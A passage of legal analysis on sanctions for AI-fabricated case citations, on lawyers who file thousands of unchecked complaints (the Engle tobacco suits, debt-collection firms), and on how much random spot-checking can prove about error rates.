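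| Does the source support the point? | Reads the relevant part | 10 minutes | A contrary decision that nobody cited |

The times are illustrative. Even the first check needs some care, because parts of an invented citation are often real. A Supreme Court case called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* exists, but not at the volume and page that ChatGPT supplied in *Mata*, and it has nothing to do with bankruptcy. The page given for *Varghese* falls within another court's decision on another subject. A lawyer who checked only the name could have accepted *Zicherman*, and one who checked only that the volume and page existed could have accepted *Varghese*.

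The quotation check would have caught the passage that first troubled Wilner in *Lacey*. The brief quoted a long sentence that strongly favoured Lacey's side from *National Steel Products*, a real California decision, but the sentence doesn't appear there. Searching the open text for a few distinctive words takes seconds, so there is almost no excuse for skipping this check after doing the first.

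Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, illustrates the third check with an opinion cited to show that appeals courts defer to the trial judge on some question, when the court in that opinion had decided the question afresh. Courts have to be more tolerant here, because lawyers honestly disagree about what a case stands for. Castel cited the Second Circuit's rule that a merely incorrect statement of law does not breach Rule 11. In theory *Park* requires lawyers to read everything, but in practice sanctions are most certain for a nonexistent case or a made-up quotation, and less certain for a strained reading of a real case.

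When a filing cites fabricated cases, courts make no allowance for the citations that turned out to be right. The closest thing to an argument for checking only a sample came in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal decided in 2026. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) reports that five filings for the borrower cited at least 23 fabricated cases, more than half of them after the bank had pointed out the problem. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the borrower's lawyer told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate, but this did not persuade them.

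The judges were right to reject this. A judge relies on particular cases, so an invented one misleads her however accurate the brief is overall. Sampling is also a poor way to find a few fakes. If the lawyers in *Lacey* had looked up five of their 27 citations at random, they would have missed both of the nonexistent cases about two times in three. Sampling makes sense when checking everything would take too long, but looking up all 27 would have taken less than an hour. The argument for checking every citation is weaker for the third question, where reading all 27 cases would take four and a half hours.

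Lawyers have also argued that an invented case does no harm if real ones support the same point. EDRM's *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out* (2026) quotes a court that called such support "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanction, because a lighter one would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law. The court in *Withers* counted the argument against the lawyer who made it. Wilner likewise gave no weight to the fact that the invented authorities in *Lacey* had described the law fairly well.

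This looks inconsistent with *Keegan*, where the Ninth Circuit spared lawyers who had investigated poorly but filed a sound complaint. Unlike that complaint, a citation to a nonexistent case is false even if the statement it is cited for is true. Because Rule 11 focuses on contentions, a lawyer could still argue that *Keegan* applies, but the courts that have considered this argument have not accepted it.

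### When the judge starts the proceedings

Opponents can ask for sanctions, but in most AI cases the judge starts the process by ordering the lawyer to explain. Appeals courts disagree about what the judge must then find. The Advisory Committee's remark about situations "akin to a contempt of court" has divided them, and Rodriguez sorts them as follows:

| What a court must find when it acts on its own initiative | Appeals courts |
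|---|---|
| The lawyer's conduct was objectively unreasonable | First, Third, Fifth, Sixth, Tenth |
| The conduct was akin to contempt | Fourth, Ninth, Eleventh |
| The lawyer acted in subjective bad faith | Second |

The Second Circuit adopted its standard in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003). The safe harbour doesn't apply to a judge's order, and the majority feared that an objective test without that protection would make lawyers hold back legitimate arguments. Judge Stefan Underhill replied in dissent that Rule 11 contains only one standard, and that the committee had been predicting when judges would act, not restricting them. His reading of the text is better. The majority's worry is fair, but it has little force for invented cases, because legitimate arguments don't need them.

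The standard decided the outcome in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer three cases that did not exist. The lawyer filed them unchecked, assuming that a respected colleague had found them. The judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and concluded he could not impose sanctions. LoDuca had also trusted a colleague and read nothing, yet Castel found bad faith. He stressed that LoDuca had made no inquiry, knew that Schwartz was out of his depth in federal law, and had lied about the holiday.

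In the Second Circuit, a merely careless signer can therefore escape Rule 11 sanctions either by using the safe harbour against an opponent's motion or by showing the judge that the mistake was honest. Judges can still respond. The *Park* panel made a disciplinary referral without imposing a Rule 11 sanction. Castel relied on "conscious avoidance", meaning that a person suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. That doctrine fits Schwartz, who searched for *Varghese* and could not find it, better than it fits someone who never searched.

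Wilner faced a similar obstacle in California, because he relied partly on a court's inherent power to punish abuse, which the Ninth Circuit allows only for bad faith or something tantamount to it. He found that the undisclosed AI use, the missing cite-check and the defective second brief together amounted to recklessness with the improper purpose of influencing his decision. Calling that purpose improper seems strained, since every brief aims to influence a decision.

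### Gunder's prediction

The best argument that Rule 11 would fail here came from Jessica Gunder in 2024. Stacy-Ann Elvy, reviewing her article in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, sets out the reasoning:

1. Courts seldom punish thin research, because they struggle to say how much research is enough.
2. They are likelier to act when a lawyer hides a controlling case on purpose, repeats an error after a warning, or misrepresents a decision.
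3. Lawyers who file AI inventions usually don't understand the technology, so they are negligent, which falls short of contempt or bad faith.
4. Rule 11 will therefore do little about most of these filings.

Courts have since mostly contradicted her conclusion. Rodriguez lists more than forty instances of federal courts sanctioning lawyers under Rule 11 for AI fabrications, and most courts treat citing a nonexistent case as a violation whatever the lawyer intended. Her first premise is sound, but it concerns inadequate research. Judges have no clear line for deciding whether a lawyer researched enough, but they can answer yes or no when asked whether *Varghese* exists.

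The third premise was plausible in 2023, when Schwartz could say it had never occurred to him that a chatbot could make up a case, but it becomes less plausible every year. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) quotes the Tenth Circuit's remark in late 2025 that it is "well-known in the legal community" that AI tools generate fake cases. A lawyer who knows this and files without checking the citations is closer to reckless than to negligent.

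Part of her argument still holds. *Cohen* was decided as she expected, and a Virginia court later followed it. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2025), a California judge found three nonexistent citations and issued only a warning. Ordinary thin research, such as a brief that omits the key decision, remains as hard to punish as it was. AI drafts can have the same flaw, which the new strictness about citations does not expose.

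### Penalties and whether they deter

Lawyers who cite invented cases have faced penalties ranging from a warning to losing their client's case. Rodriguez found that, up to late 2025, fines on individual lawyers were between $250 and $7,500. Fee awards and some later fines have been much larger. The order in *Gardner v. Combs* (2025) lists typical examples, including a $1,000 fine in a New York case and, in a New Mexico case, a $1,500 fine, compulsory training and a report to the disciplinary boards of three states. In Indiana, a magistrate judge recommended a $15,000 fine, but the trial judge cut it to $6,000 because the lawyer had since tried to educate himself.

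According to Rovini, the size of the penalty depends on the number of fabrications, whether they include false quotations, their effect on the case, and above all what the lawyer did after learning of them. In *LeTennier* the lawyer paid $5,000 for the fabrications and $2,500 for a frivolous appeal, and the client paid another $2,500.

Some judges remove whatever the lawyer stood to gain. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* reports that in the Kansas patent case, Judge Robinson let the lawyers delete the false citations but not replace them with real ones. This fits the offence well, since a lawyer allowed to substitute real cases would have gained extra time for research. Other judges impose penalties that extend to the lawyer's other cases. In *Billups*, a Mississippi judge removed the lawyers from the case, ordered an audit of their filings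 in it and, according to *ai sanction cases archive* (2025), made them send the sanctions order to the judge in each of their other pending cases.

The evidence that sanctions deter fabricated citations is poor. *Mata* was front-page news, and the number of known cases then rose for almost three years. The Indiana magistrate judge concluded that earlier penalties had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". But over the same period AI drafting was spreading and judges were learning to look for fabrications, so the count could have risen even if sanctions had made each lawyer more careful. The fall in 2026 is equally weak evidence that sanctions work, because better tools may explain it.

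Repeat offenders are more telling, because they show that a few people carry on even after being caught. Feldman continued after several warnings, and the lawyer in *LeTennier* filed most of his invented citations after the first complaint. In a Pennsylvania trademark case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found at least eight invented citations and learned that a lawyer in the New York firm responsible had used AI in at least two other cases. Lawyers who stopped after a first fine do not reappear in the records, so nobody can say how common they are.

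According to Rodriguez, deterrence theory holds that a punishment's effect depends on how certain, severe and swift it is. Punishment for citing nonexistent cases ought to become more certain, since any reader can look them up in two minutes. This will happen more slowly for false quotations and misread cases, which fewer readers check, so the same fine deters these less.

The professional consequences may deter lawyers more than the fine. Calvert describes a Massachusetts judge who refused in May 2026 to let T. Michael Morgan appear in a case because of the eight invented citations in *Wadsworth*, more than a year after the Wyoming sanction. Robinson and colleagues cite a Florida appeals court that believes it must refer any lawyer who cites nonexistent authority to the state bar.

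Wilner hoped that lawyers would take more care if their clients could lose motions over invented citations. That probably works, but Lacey lost her chance at the documents though she had done nothing wrong. Fining her lawyers more heavily would have put the penalty on the people who could have prevented the error.

### Checking the other side's brief

Judges have started to expect opposing counsel to catch fabricated citations too. In *Dec v. Mullin*, in March 2026, the Seventh Circuit criticised a lawyer for citing nonexistent cases and a made-up quotation, then added that opposing counsel's failure to catch them "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". It did not sanction opposing counsel. Rule 11 would give it little basis to do so, since signers certify only their own papers. Barago, a litigation partner, bases the duty to check an opponent's citations on a lawyer's obligation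 to represent a client diligently.

Expecting opposing lawyers to check citations is reasonable in terms of the work involved. A lawyer who has to answer a brief must read its main cases anyway, so she will find out with little extra work if one doesn't exist. These checks also work when the side that made the errors is honest about them. In April 2026 lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner told the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell that its emergency motion in a bankruptcy case contained errors. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its filings, reported the AI errors to the judge and submitted a corrected version.

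Whether the opponent gets paid for this work depends largely on whether it was the first to point out the false citations. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 to a party whose lawyers had found the false citations and kept detailed bills. In *Flycatcher*, a co-defendant's lawyers first wrote privately to Feldman and went to the judge when he did nothing, and Failla allowed them to seek their fees. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a defendant asked for fees only after others had exposed the fabrications. The judge refused because the defendant's own reply had not mentioned them and it could not show any hours spent on them. The court in *Noland* also denied the opponents fees because they had not pointed out the false citations.

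This rewards opponents for checking citations, but only when they find a false one. If one citation in a hundred is false, about 74% of briefs with thirty citations contain no false ones, and an opponent who spends $300 checking every citation in such a brief cannot recover the money.

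## Mass filing and the excuse that there was too much to check

A lawyer can look up thirty citations in an hour, so having too many to check is a weak excuse. The excuse is stronger when someone signs thousands of items and each takes longer to check than a citation. Several American law firms faced this problem well before generative AI, through their use of lists of names, form complaints and collection software, and judges had to decide whether the volume excused them.

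### Smokers who had died before they sued

In 1994 Florida smokers sued the main cigarette makers in a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. The class had perhaps 700,000 members. In 1999 a jury found that smoking causes certain diseases and that the companies had been negligent. In December 2006 the Florida Supreme Court broke up the class because issues such as the cause of illness differed from smoker to smoker. Former members could still rely on the jury's findings if they filed their own suits by 11 January 2008.

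Norwood Wilner, a lawyer in Jacksonville, had collected the names of thousands of people interested in suing. He had told them that he could not represent them individually and that the class action was their best chance, according to *In re Engle Cases* (2017), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. After the class broke up, he tried to reach them and often failed. In January 2008 he and another lawyer, Charlie Farah, filed about 3,700 complaints for 4,432 plaintiffs, some of whom Wilner had not heard from in more than ten years. An investigator later found only 45 agreements signed before the filing that authorised a lawsuit.

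Wilner said his firm lacked "the ability to contact 7,000 people in a year". Over 250 working days, that is 28 people a day, so two employees could have telephoned everyone at least once. He was right that many would not have answered, but he could have sent them in 2007 the letter he sent to 2,756 of the plaintiffs in 2009 and 2010, after filing the suits. It asked about their smoking and for permission to represent them, and 1,807 replied.

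The tobacco companies moved the state cases to federal court, where the judges paused them until October 2010. The judges then ordered both sides to review each of the roughly 3,800 remaining cases individually. Wilner preferred to go through his own files, writing that interviewing the plaintiffs would produce information that "would not be worth much to anyone". The companies did their own search and found people whose claims courts had already decided, including a woman whose case Wilner had taken to trial and lost fourteen years earlier.

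At a hearing in June 2011, one of the judges asked the plaintiffs' lawyer how many complaints he could certify under Rule 11 that day. "Twenty-eight hundred and whatever the last two digits are," he answered. He told the judges that his firm had been in touch with every plaintiff within the past six months, except for 332 he had lost track of. His records later showed contact with between 1,320 and 2,231 of about 2,900 plaintiffs.

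The judges made him send every remaining plaintiff a three-page questionnaire with 14 questions. By the deadline, 1,724 had come back. They showed that 521 of the plaintiffs had died before Wilner and Farah filed complaints in their names describing their suffering in the present tense. The lawyers had also sued over the deaths of 66 plaintiffs who were alive. The judges eventually counted 588 personal injury suits on behalf of dead people, one of whom had died 29 years before the filing. Other plaintiffs had never smoked, had never lived in Florida or had never agreed to sue. In the summer of 2012, a juror in one tobacco trial turned out to be a plaintiff in another of the suits, which she had not known about.

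In all, the judges found 1,250 suits that deserved sanctions, about a third of the total. They thought the true number was probably higher.

### Why the judges rejected the excuse

Wilner and Farah argued that errors were inevitable with so many cases and a fixed deadline. They said they could either file only the claims they had fully checked, and many people with good claims would lose them for ever, or file for everyone and include some bad claims. They added that no other lawyers within 150 miles were willing and competent to take tobacco cases.

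This is a better excuse than most users of AI could offer, because Wilner did not choose the date or the number of sick smokers in Florida. A lawyer who asks an AI system for fifty complaints chooses the number herself.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected the excuse in 2014 when it upheld the dismissal of the dead plaintiffs' cases. It noted that the trial judges had repeatedly told Wilner that his duties were "not diluted even by an ocean of claims". If he lacked the resources, he should have brought in another firm or cut the number of claims to one he could manage. Two large firms did join him in 2011 and 2012, so help was available. He also knew how much his firm could check. In a 2003 brief he had told the Florida Supreme Court that his firm could not pursue individual suits for its 1,800 clients because of the time and expense,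 but five years later he filed twice that many.

The trial judges held in 2017 that a lawyer owes the same duty "regardless of whether he files one complaint or 10,000 complaints". Otherwise, they reasoned, a lawyer could flood a court with lawsuits and be less responsible for each one because there were so many. That is a strong reason, because accepting the excuse would reward lawyers for filing more unchecked suits, which the rule is meant to prevent.

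A lawyer owes the same duty for each complaint but does not have to be right about every one. In a footnote, the judges allowed that a lawyer handling many litigants may make "occasional mistakes or misunderstandings" without deserving a sanction. They did not say how many mistakes would be too many, and did not need to, because a third of the suits were baseless and there had been hardly any inquiry before filing.

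The checks would also have cost little compared with what they would have saved. The judges put the cost to the public of an average personal injury case at $6,983. If half an hour of a paralegal's time cost $50 and exposed 90% of baseless suits, checking would have been worthwhile if more than one suit in 126 was baseless. Wilner had good reason to expect a far higher rate before he filed, because his clients had been ill from smoking a decade earlier, and checking a modest sample would very likely have confirmed it. Judge Marcia Morales Howard remarked that it was "just too easy these days" to learn whether a person had died.

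The deadline does, however, justify filing some claims unchecked. If a valid claim was worth $50,000 to a smoker or the smoker's family, and a baseless one cost the court $7,000, then filing for somebody the lawyer could not reach was worth the risk when the claim had more than about a one-in-eight chance of being valid. Judge Timothy Corrigan told Wilner that he could understand filing to beat the deadline, but not why nobody had sorted the cases out in the years that followed.

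Wilner could have told the court in 2008 that he had not reached hundreds of the plaintiffs and asked for time to find them, much as Rule 11 lets a signer mark a factual contention as still awaiting evidence. He knew how to correct a complaint, since he and Farah filed at least 90 motions to change the plaintiff when a smoker died after the suit began. He claimed that by June 2008 he had found survivors for nearly 400 of the dead plaintiffs, yet he told nobody the complaints were wrong. His silence hurt the families he said he was protecting. A dead person cannot bring a personal injury claim, but relatives can sue over a death, and the judges concluded that he had made it impossible for them to pursue whatever claims they had.

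He also relied on a Florida ethics opinion that allows a lawyer to file suit for a client who has disappeared, to stop the time limit from running. The judges found that the opinion did not apply because it concerned a lawyer who had a signed contract and had lost touch with the client through no fault of his own. Wilner had no contract with most of these people and could not say he had lost touch with them through no fault of his own.

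### What 1,250 baseless suits cost

Rule 11 covered only part of this conduct. The 588 suits began in state court, where the federal rule does not apply, so the judges relied on the lawyers' "later advocating" them in federal court. Because the judges acted on their own initiative, Eleventh Circuit case law required conduct akin to contempt. The judges read that standard to include recklessness, which they found in Wilner's assurances that people were alive and willing to sue when he did not know whether they were.

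Wilner and Farah had also voluntarily dropped many of the other suits, but only after the questionnaires began to come back. Rule 11 does not let a judge start proceedings and impose a fine once a case has ended that way. The judges instead used a federal statute that makes lawyers pay for needlessly multiplying proceedings, and the court's inherent power to punish abuse, for those suits.

The tobacco companies had asked for Rule 11 sanctions themselves, but they withdrew the request when they settled the remaining cases. A defendant facing thousands of suits has a strong motive to drop a sanctions motion in exchange for a settlement, so opponents may have the least incentive to challenge bad filings when there are the most of them.

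To set the amount, the judges took a 1982 estimate by the Rand Institute for Civil Justice of what a federal personal injury case costs taxpayers, adjusted it for inflation to $6,983.42, and multiplied it by 1,250. They added $435,129.12 for the investigation, for a total of $9,164,404.12. They wrote that lowering the sum because it looked too large would give the lawyers a break for filing so many bad suits.

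The investigator, the local U.S. Attorney's office, had wanted the two firms to lose all their fees. It argued that a modest fine per case would only lead other lawyers to calculate whether fees from the good suits exceeded the fines for the bad ones. The judges thought taking all the fees went too far, because some of the money was earned on genuine claims. But the lawyers' fees were well above the sanction. Under a disputed agreement, Wilner and Farah were due at least 40% of about $39 million in fees, or $15.6 million.

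Jax Daily Record's *State Supreme Court finds attorney Charlie Farah Jr. violated Bar rules* reports that the sanction was later reduced to $4.33 million, and that Wilner and Farah each paid half. The reduced sanction came to about $3,460 for each baseless suit and was less than half of what the judges thought the conduct had cost the public. Most of the money went to legal aid, according to The Florida Bar Foundation's *Federal court entrusts Foundation with $3.6 million award* (2019).

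The professional penalties took longer. Florida's Supreme Court suspended Wilner for 91 days in 2022, and in February 2025 it found that Farah had also broken the bar's rules. Farah's firm had brought in only 163 of the cases, and he had worked mostly behind the scenes, but his name was in the signature block of all of them and he had agreed to split the fees evenly.

### Four seconds for each complaint

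Debt collection reached this scale through software. Banks sell unpaid credit card accounts in bulk to companies called debt buyers, usually for a fraction of what the customers owe, and the buyers hire law firms to sue. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids a collector to make false or misleading statements to get a consumer to pay. Courts have held that a lawyer's signature on a collection letter implies that a lawyer has considered the case, so the letter is misleading if none has. This test, called meaningful attorney involvement, differs from Rule 11 because it protects the debtor from a false impression and the debtor enforces it by suing the law firm.

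The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), from the Second Circuit. A collector for a magazine publisher sent about a million letters a year under a lawyer's printed signature, including one seeking $9.42. The court held that it was not enough for the lawyer to approve the form letter and the computer procedure without seeing any individual files. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer did look at each debtor's data, for a few seconds each. The Seventh Circuit called that work "ministerial" because he checked the data for errors without forming a view on whether the person owed the money.

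Those cases were about letters, but in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, Judge Kevin McNulty (2014) applied the test to a lawsuit. Midland Funding, a debt buyer, had acquired Daniel Bock's credit card debt. It sent his details electronically to Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, which demanded $8,021.57 and then sued him.

The firm's staff checked that Midland's data was complete. Software screened out debtors who had died, gone bankrupt or had no valid address, and looked for duplicate claims and for debtors with lawyers. Other employees checked that the time limit for suing had not passed, then filled in a form to generate a one-page complaint. The complaint then went to Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved all of the firm's New Jersey complaints. He saw it on one screen and a summary of Midland's data on another. If they matched and nothing had been flagged, he typed "GD", for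 "good", which signed the complaint.

Gulko usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day and sometimes as many as 1,000. On 20 October 2011 he reviewed 673 and rejected ten. Computer records showed that Bock's was open for four seconds. If he spent that long on each, the day's review took about 45 minutes.

McNulty had no objection to the software or the staff, and wrote that the Act "does not mandate drudgery". His objection was to what everyone had left out. The complaint opened by alleging that Midland owned Bock's account, but no person or computer at the firm had looked at the agreement that transferred the debt to Midland, or at the contract between Bock and the bank. McNulty held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer who signs it has:

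1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it; and
2. made an inquiry, reasonable under the circumstances, that is sufficient for a good-faith belief that facts and law support it.

He took the second requirement from Rule 11 and its New Jersey counterpart, because they spell out what a lawyer's signature represents. But Pressler & Pressler violated the debt-collection statute, and a sound claim did not excuse the firm, because its false statement was the implication that a lawyer had looked into the claim. Bock did not deny the debt in the federal case, and he had settled Midland's suit for $3,000. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit's *Keegan* decision protects a signer from sanctions for poor investigation if the complaint turns out to be sound.

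The firm argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that forms and computers are enough to handle them. The argument has some merit, since a plausible, routine claim needs less inquiry than an unusual one. McNulty left some room for it, writing that the four seconds might have mattered less if the lawyer had learned indirectly what the card agreement or the chain of ownership contained. On that reasoning, a lawyer who has studied a bank's standard card agreement once would not need to reread it for each of 600 customers. She would still have to find out whether a particular customer's account was in the bundle that the debt buyer bought.

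Other judges have required more. In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), a New York federal judge held that the signing lawyer must review the contract and the creditor's own file, and cannot rely on another law firm's earlier review instead. McNulty preferred a general principle that later cases could make more specific.

Meeting his standard would not have ruined the business. If a proper review took five minutes, one lawyer could do 96 in an eight-hour day, and Pressler & Pressler would have needed seven lawyers for the work Gulko did on 20 October. At $300 an hour, each review would cost $25. Suppose the reviews caught 90% of the suits against people who did not owe the money, and each of those suits would otherwise cost the defendant $8,000. The reviews would then save defendants more than they cost the firm if more than about one suit in 290 was wrong.

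But the firm itself had a financial incentive to check less. Bock's damages were $1,000, the most the statute allows without proof of loss. Ignoring legal fees, a firm that saves $25 on each complaint comes out ahead unless more than one debtor in forty sues it and wins.

Pressler & Pressler appealed, and in 2016 the Third Circuit set the judgment aside without deciding how much review a lawyer owes. The Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Spokeo v. Robins*, that breach of a statute does not by itself entitle a person to sue in federal court, so the appeals court sent the case back to determine whether Bock had suffered a concrete harm. McNulty (2017), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that he had, and said he would enter the same judgment again. He explained that the harm was the misrepresentation, since a consumer has no right to have a lawyer review the case, only to "truthful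 information about whether such review has occurred". A collector who writes letters can avoid the problem by not using a lawyer's name, but a lawyer who files a complaint must sign it, and the signature certifies an inquiry.

### One lawyer's signature on 138,000 suits

The largest numbers come from a Georgia case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices consumer finance, sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates and its three partners in 2014 under the same debt-collection statute and its own consumer protection law. Its allegations, which were never tested at trial, appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2015).

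The agency alleged that the firm had filed about 350,000 collection suits in Georgia from 2009 to 2013, with 8 to 16 lawyers and hundreds of other staff. The staff decided which debtors to sue, worked out how much each owed and drafted the complaints, while the lawyers checked spelling and grammar. One lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in 2009 and 2010, or roughly 1,300 a week.

The judge wrote that a lawyer who did nothing else for forty hours a week would have had less than a minute for each suit. That is a miscalculation, since 2,400 minutes divided by 1,300 suits is about 1.8 minutes each. The correction helps the firm very little, because a lawyer would have had that long only by spending every working minute signing complaints. The agency also alleged that the firm expected its lawyers to spend no more than one minute on each complaint.

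Most of the suits ended in a settlement or a default judgment, which a court grants when the defendant does not respond. When consumers responded, the firm routinely dropped the case. It dropped about 155 a week, and consumers who hired lawyers were almost four times as likely to have their cases dropped. The agency believed that the firm often did this because it could not prove what it had alleged. If so, the firm was leaving the people it sued to check its claims, and most of them never did.

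In July 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, so she decided what the law required without deciding what the firm had done. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then announced a proposed consent order, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The firm would pay $3.1 million and could sue only if its lawyers had reviewed specified documents about the consumer's debt, and it would have to record each review.

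The penalty was about $9 for each of the 350,000 Georgia suits. A five-minute review of each at $300 an hour would have cost $8.75 million, so if the allegations were right, skipping the reviews saved money even after the fine. The duty to keep records is probably the more useful part of the order. A regulator can compare a log of documents and times with the number of suits filed, and a lawyer who claims to have reviewed 1,300 files in a week has to account for the hours.

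| Case | Volume | Law applied | What each filing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engle* | About 3,700 complaints at one deadline | Rule 11, a statute on wasteful litigation, inherent power | A living plaintiff who had agreed to sue and whose facts fitted the claim |
| *Bock* | 673 complaints reviewed in a day | Debt-collection statute | Careful review by the signing lawyer and a reasonable inquiry |
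| *Hanna* | 138,000 suits signed by one lawyer in two years (alleged) | Debt-collection and consumer protection statutes | A lawyer's review of specified documents, with a record (consent order) |

### What software could do and what it missed

Pressler & Pressler had an outside company run every debtor's details through its computers, partly to find out whether the person had died. Wilner omitted this check, which would have exposed most of the 588 suits for dead smokers at a trivial cost per name. Nothing in *Bock* discourages a firm from using such checks on every item.

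Gulko's own review was weaker than the software's, and only partly because it was so brief. He compared the complaint with Midland's data, but the firm had produced the complaint by filling in a form with that same data. The comparison could catch copying errors, which software seldom makes, but not a wrong person, a wrong amount or a debt Midland did not own. Even a ten-minute comparison would have verified almost nothing. Wilner's plan to review his own files had the same defect, since the stale names had come from those files.

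A lawyer who uses AI to turn a client's spreadsheet into 500 complaints could repeat both mistakes. She could carefully read each complaint against the spreadsheet and still sue the wrong people. To meet McNulty's standard, she would have to check the entries against contracts or payment records, or with the client.

### AI and the number of filings

Wilner needed more than ten years to gather his names, and the collection firms needed special software and large staffs. An AI system can now draft a complaint for anyone who describes a grievance to it. In the sample of federal complaints that Williams cites, a detector flagged about 18% for AI-written text in 2026, which is the best available sign of how many people use AI this way.

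That figure measures how people write complaints and gives only a rough idea of how many more they file. If everyone whose complaint was flagged would have sued anyway, AI has added nothing to the total, but if none of them would have and other filings held steady, the total has grown by about a fifth. The increase could be larger if the detector misses AI text that lawyers have edited. Some increase seems likely, because more suits are worth bringing when drafting takes less time and money. The effect is probably largest among people without lawyers, for whom writing a complaint used to be hardest.

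Judges have some ways to deal with a lawyer who uses AI at volume. In *Billups*, for example, the court ordered notices to other judges. Courts that look across a lawyer's cases in this way can notice a pattern that no single judge would see, as the *Engle* judges did once they had all of Wilner's cases.

Other courts are asking for more at filing. Like the *Hanna* consent order, the Tenth Circuit's new certificate of human checking makes the signer vouch for a particular check. But it covers only authorities and quotations, so a filing with genuine citations and a false account of the facts would satisfy it. It also doesn't require a log, and without one a false certificate is hard to detect.

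Defendants can check the papers they receive and seek attorney's fees, as some have done over fabricated citations. This works less well against mass filing. The tobacco companies could afford to compile their own lists of bad cases but still gave up their sanctions motion in the settlement. Most of the people the Hanna firm sued never answered the lawsuits.

Judges have few good responses when the extra complaints come from thousands of different people. Wilner could have hired help or filed fewer suits, but those remedies suit one person who signs too many complaints to check. A tenant who uses AI to write a single complaint against a landlord has plenty of time to check it. If ten thousand tenants do the same, each may have made a reasonable inquiry, and the courts will still have ten thousand more complaints to read. Four federal judges spent nearly two and a half years sorting out the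 *Engle* cases, even though they could question one lawyer, order him to send out questionnaires and make him pay.

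## Spot-checking and what a sample can certify

When there is too much to check, the obvious thing to try is a spot-check, in which someone verifies part of a batch and draws a conclusion about the rest. Lawyers already do this when they hand over documents from collections of millions. Before Norwood Wilner filed about 3,700 complaints for Florida smokers, he could have picked twenty at random and tried to telephone the plaintiffs. That would have taken an afternoon and would almost certainly have shown that his list was bad, but he would still not have known which of the other complaints to leave out.

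### What a clean sample proves

The sample has to be random, meaning every item in the batch has the same chance of selection. A lawyer who looks up the ten citations she recognises will probably find ten real cases, but she will learn little about the other citations, because AI systems make the fewest mistakes about famous cases.

Suppose a fraction p of the items in a large batch are wrong. A random item is right with probability 1 − p, so n random items are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the batch is wrong, 100 random checks find no errors 37% of the time, and 300 find none about 5% of the time. When p is small, the probability of finding no errors is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

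By the rule of three, if n random items contain no errors, then with 95% confidence the error rate in the batch is below about 3/n. The "95% confidence" means that a batch with a higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The rule assumes that checks catch every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, 300 checks are equivalent to 240 perfect ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.25%.

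Suppose a lawyer looks up ten citations at random from a brief with 40, two of which are invented. The chance that the first invented citation is outside her sample is 30/40, and if it is, the chance that the second is also outside is 29/39. She therefore has a 56% chance of missing both.

| Citations looked up | Chance of missing both fakes | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 1% |
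| 10 | 56% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 24% |
| 31 | 5% | 60% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% |

She would need to look up 31 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, and by then she might as well check the other nine. The rule of three is only rough for such a small sample, but the exact calculation is no more reassuring. If nine of the 40 were invented, ten random lookups would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

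If a reviewer checks 300 of 100,000 documents at random and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. That still allows for anything from no errors to nearly 1,000. If there were ten errors, the reviewer would have to check about 26,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there were only one, the reviewer would have to check 95,000. A small sample can rule out a high error rate, but finding the last error by sampling takes nearly as much work as checking everything.

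Batch size hardly affects how well a sample measures an error rate. If 300 documents sampled from ten million contain no errors, that puts the error rate below about 1%, which still allows up to about 100,000 errors. A signer who keeps the sample at 300 as output grows can keep reporting the same low rate while the number of possible undetected errors rises in proportion to output.

A small sample of the smokers' suits would have been enough to show that something was wrong. The judges later found about a third of the complaints baseless, so the chance that twenty random ones would all have been sound is roughly one in 4,000. On average, about seven would have been bad. If Wilner had found seven, he could have concluded that the true rate was probably between 15% and 60%, a wide range, but even 15% would have been disastrous. Dropping those seven would still have left more than 1,200 bad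 suits in the batch.

### Estimating a rate and clearing an item

The twenty calls would have provided an estimate of the error rate, but they would not have cleared any complaint that nobody had checked. A low error rate among other people's complaints is weak evidence that a particular smoker is alive and wants to sue. Rule 11 requires a separate inquiry for every paper filed.

A small sample can show that a batch is bad much more easily than it can show that a batch is good. By the earlier figures for these suits, half an hour of checking was worthwhile if more than about one suit in 126 was baseless. If Wilner's twenty calls had all gone well, as many as 14% of the suits could still have been baseless, so he would not have been justified in skipping the rest. He would have needed about 378 clean checks, a tenth of the batch, to justify stopping on those figures. Even then, the judges'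 view that a lawyer owes the same duty on one complaint or 10,000 would have counted against him, because nobody would have looked into the other 3,300 suits.

The arithmetic and the case law therefore differ for large batches with low error rates, though less so in discovery, where a different rule governs the signature.

### Sampling in document discovery

In discovery, each side must find and hand over the documents that respond to the other's requests. It may hold back privileged documents, such as confidential letters to its lawyers. In a large case the search covers millions of emails.

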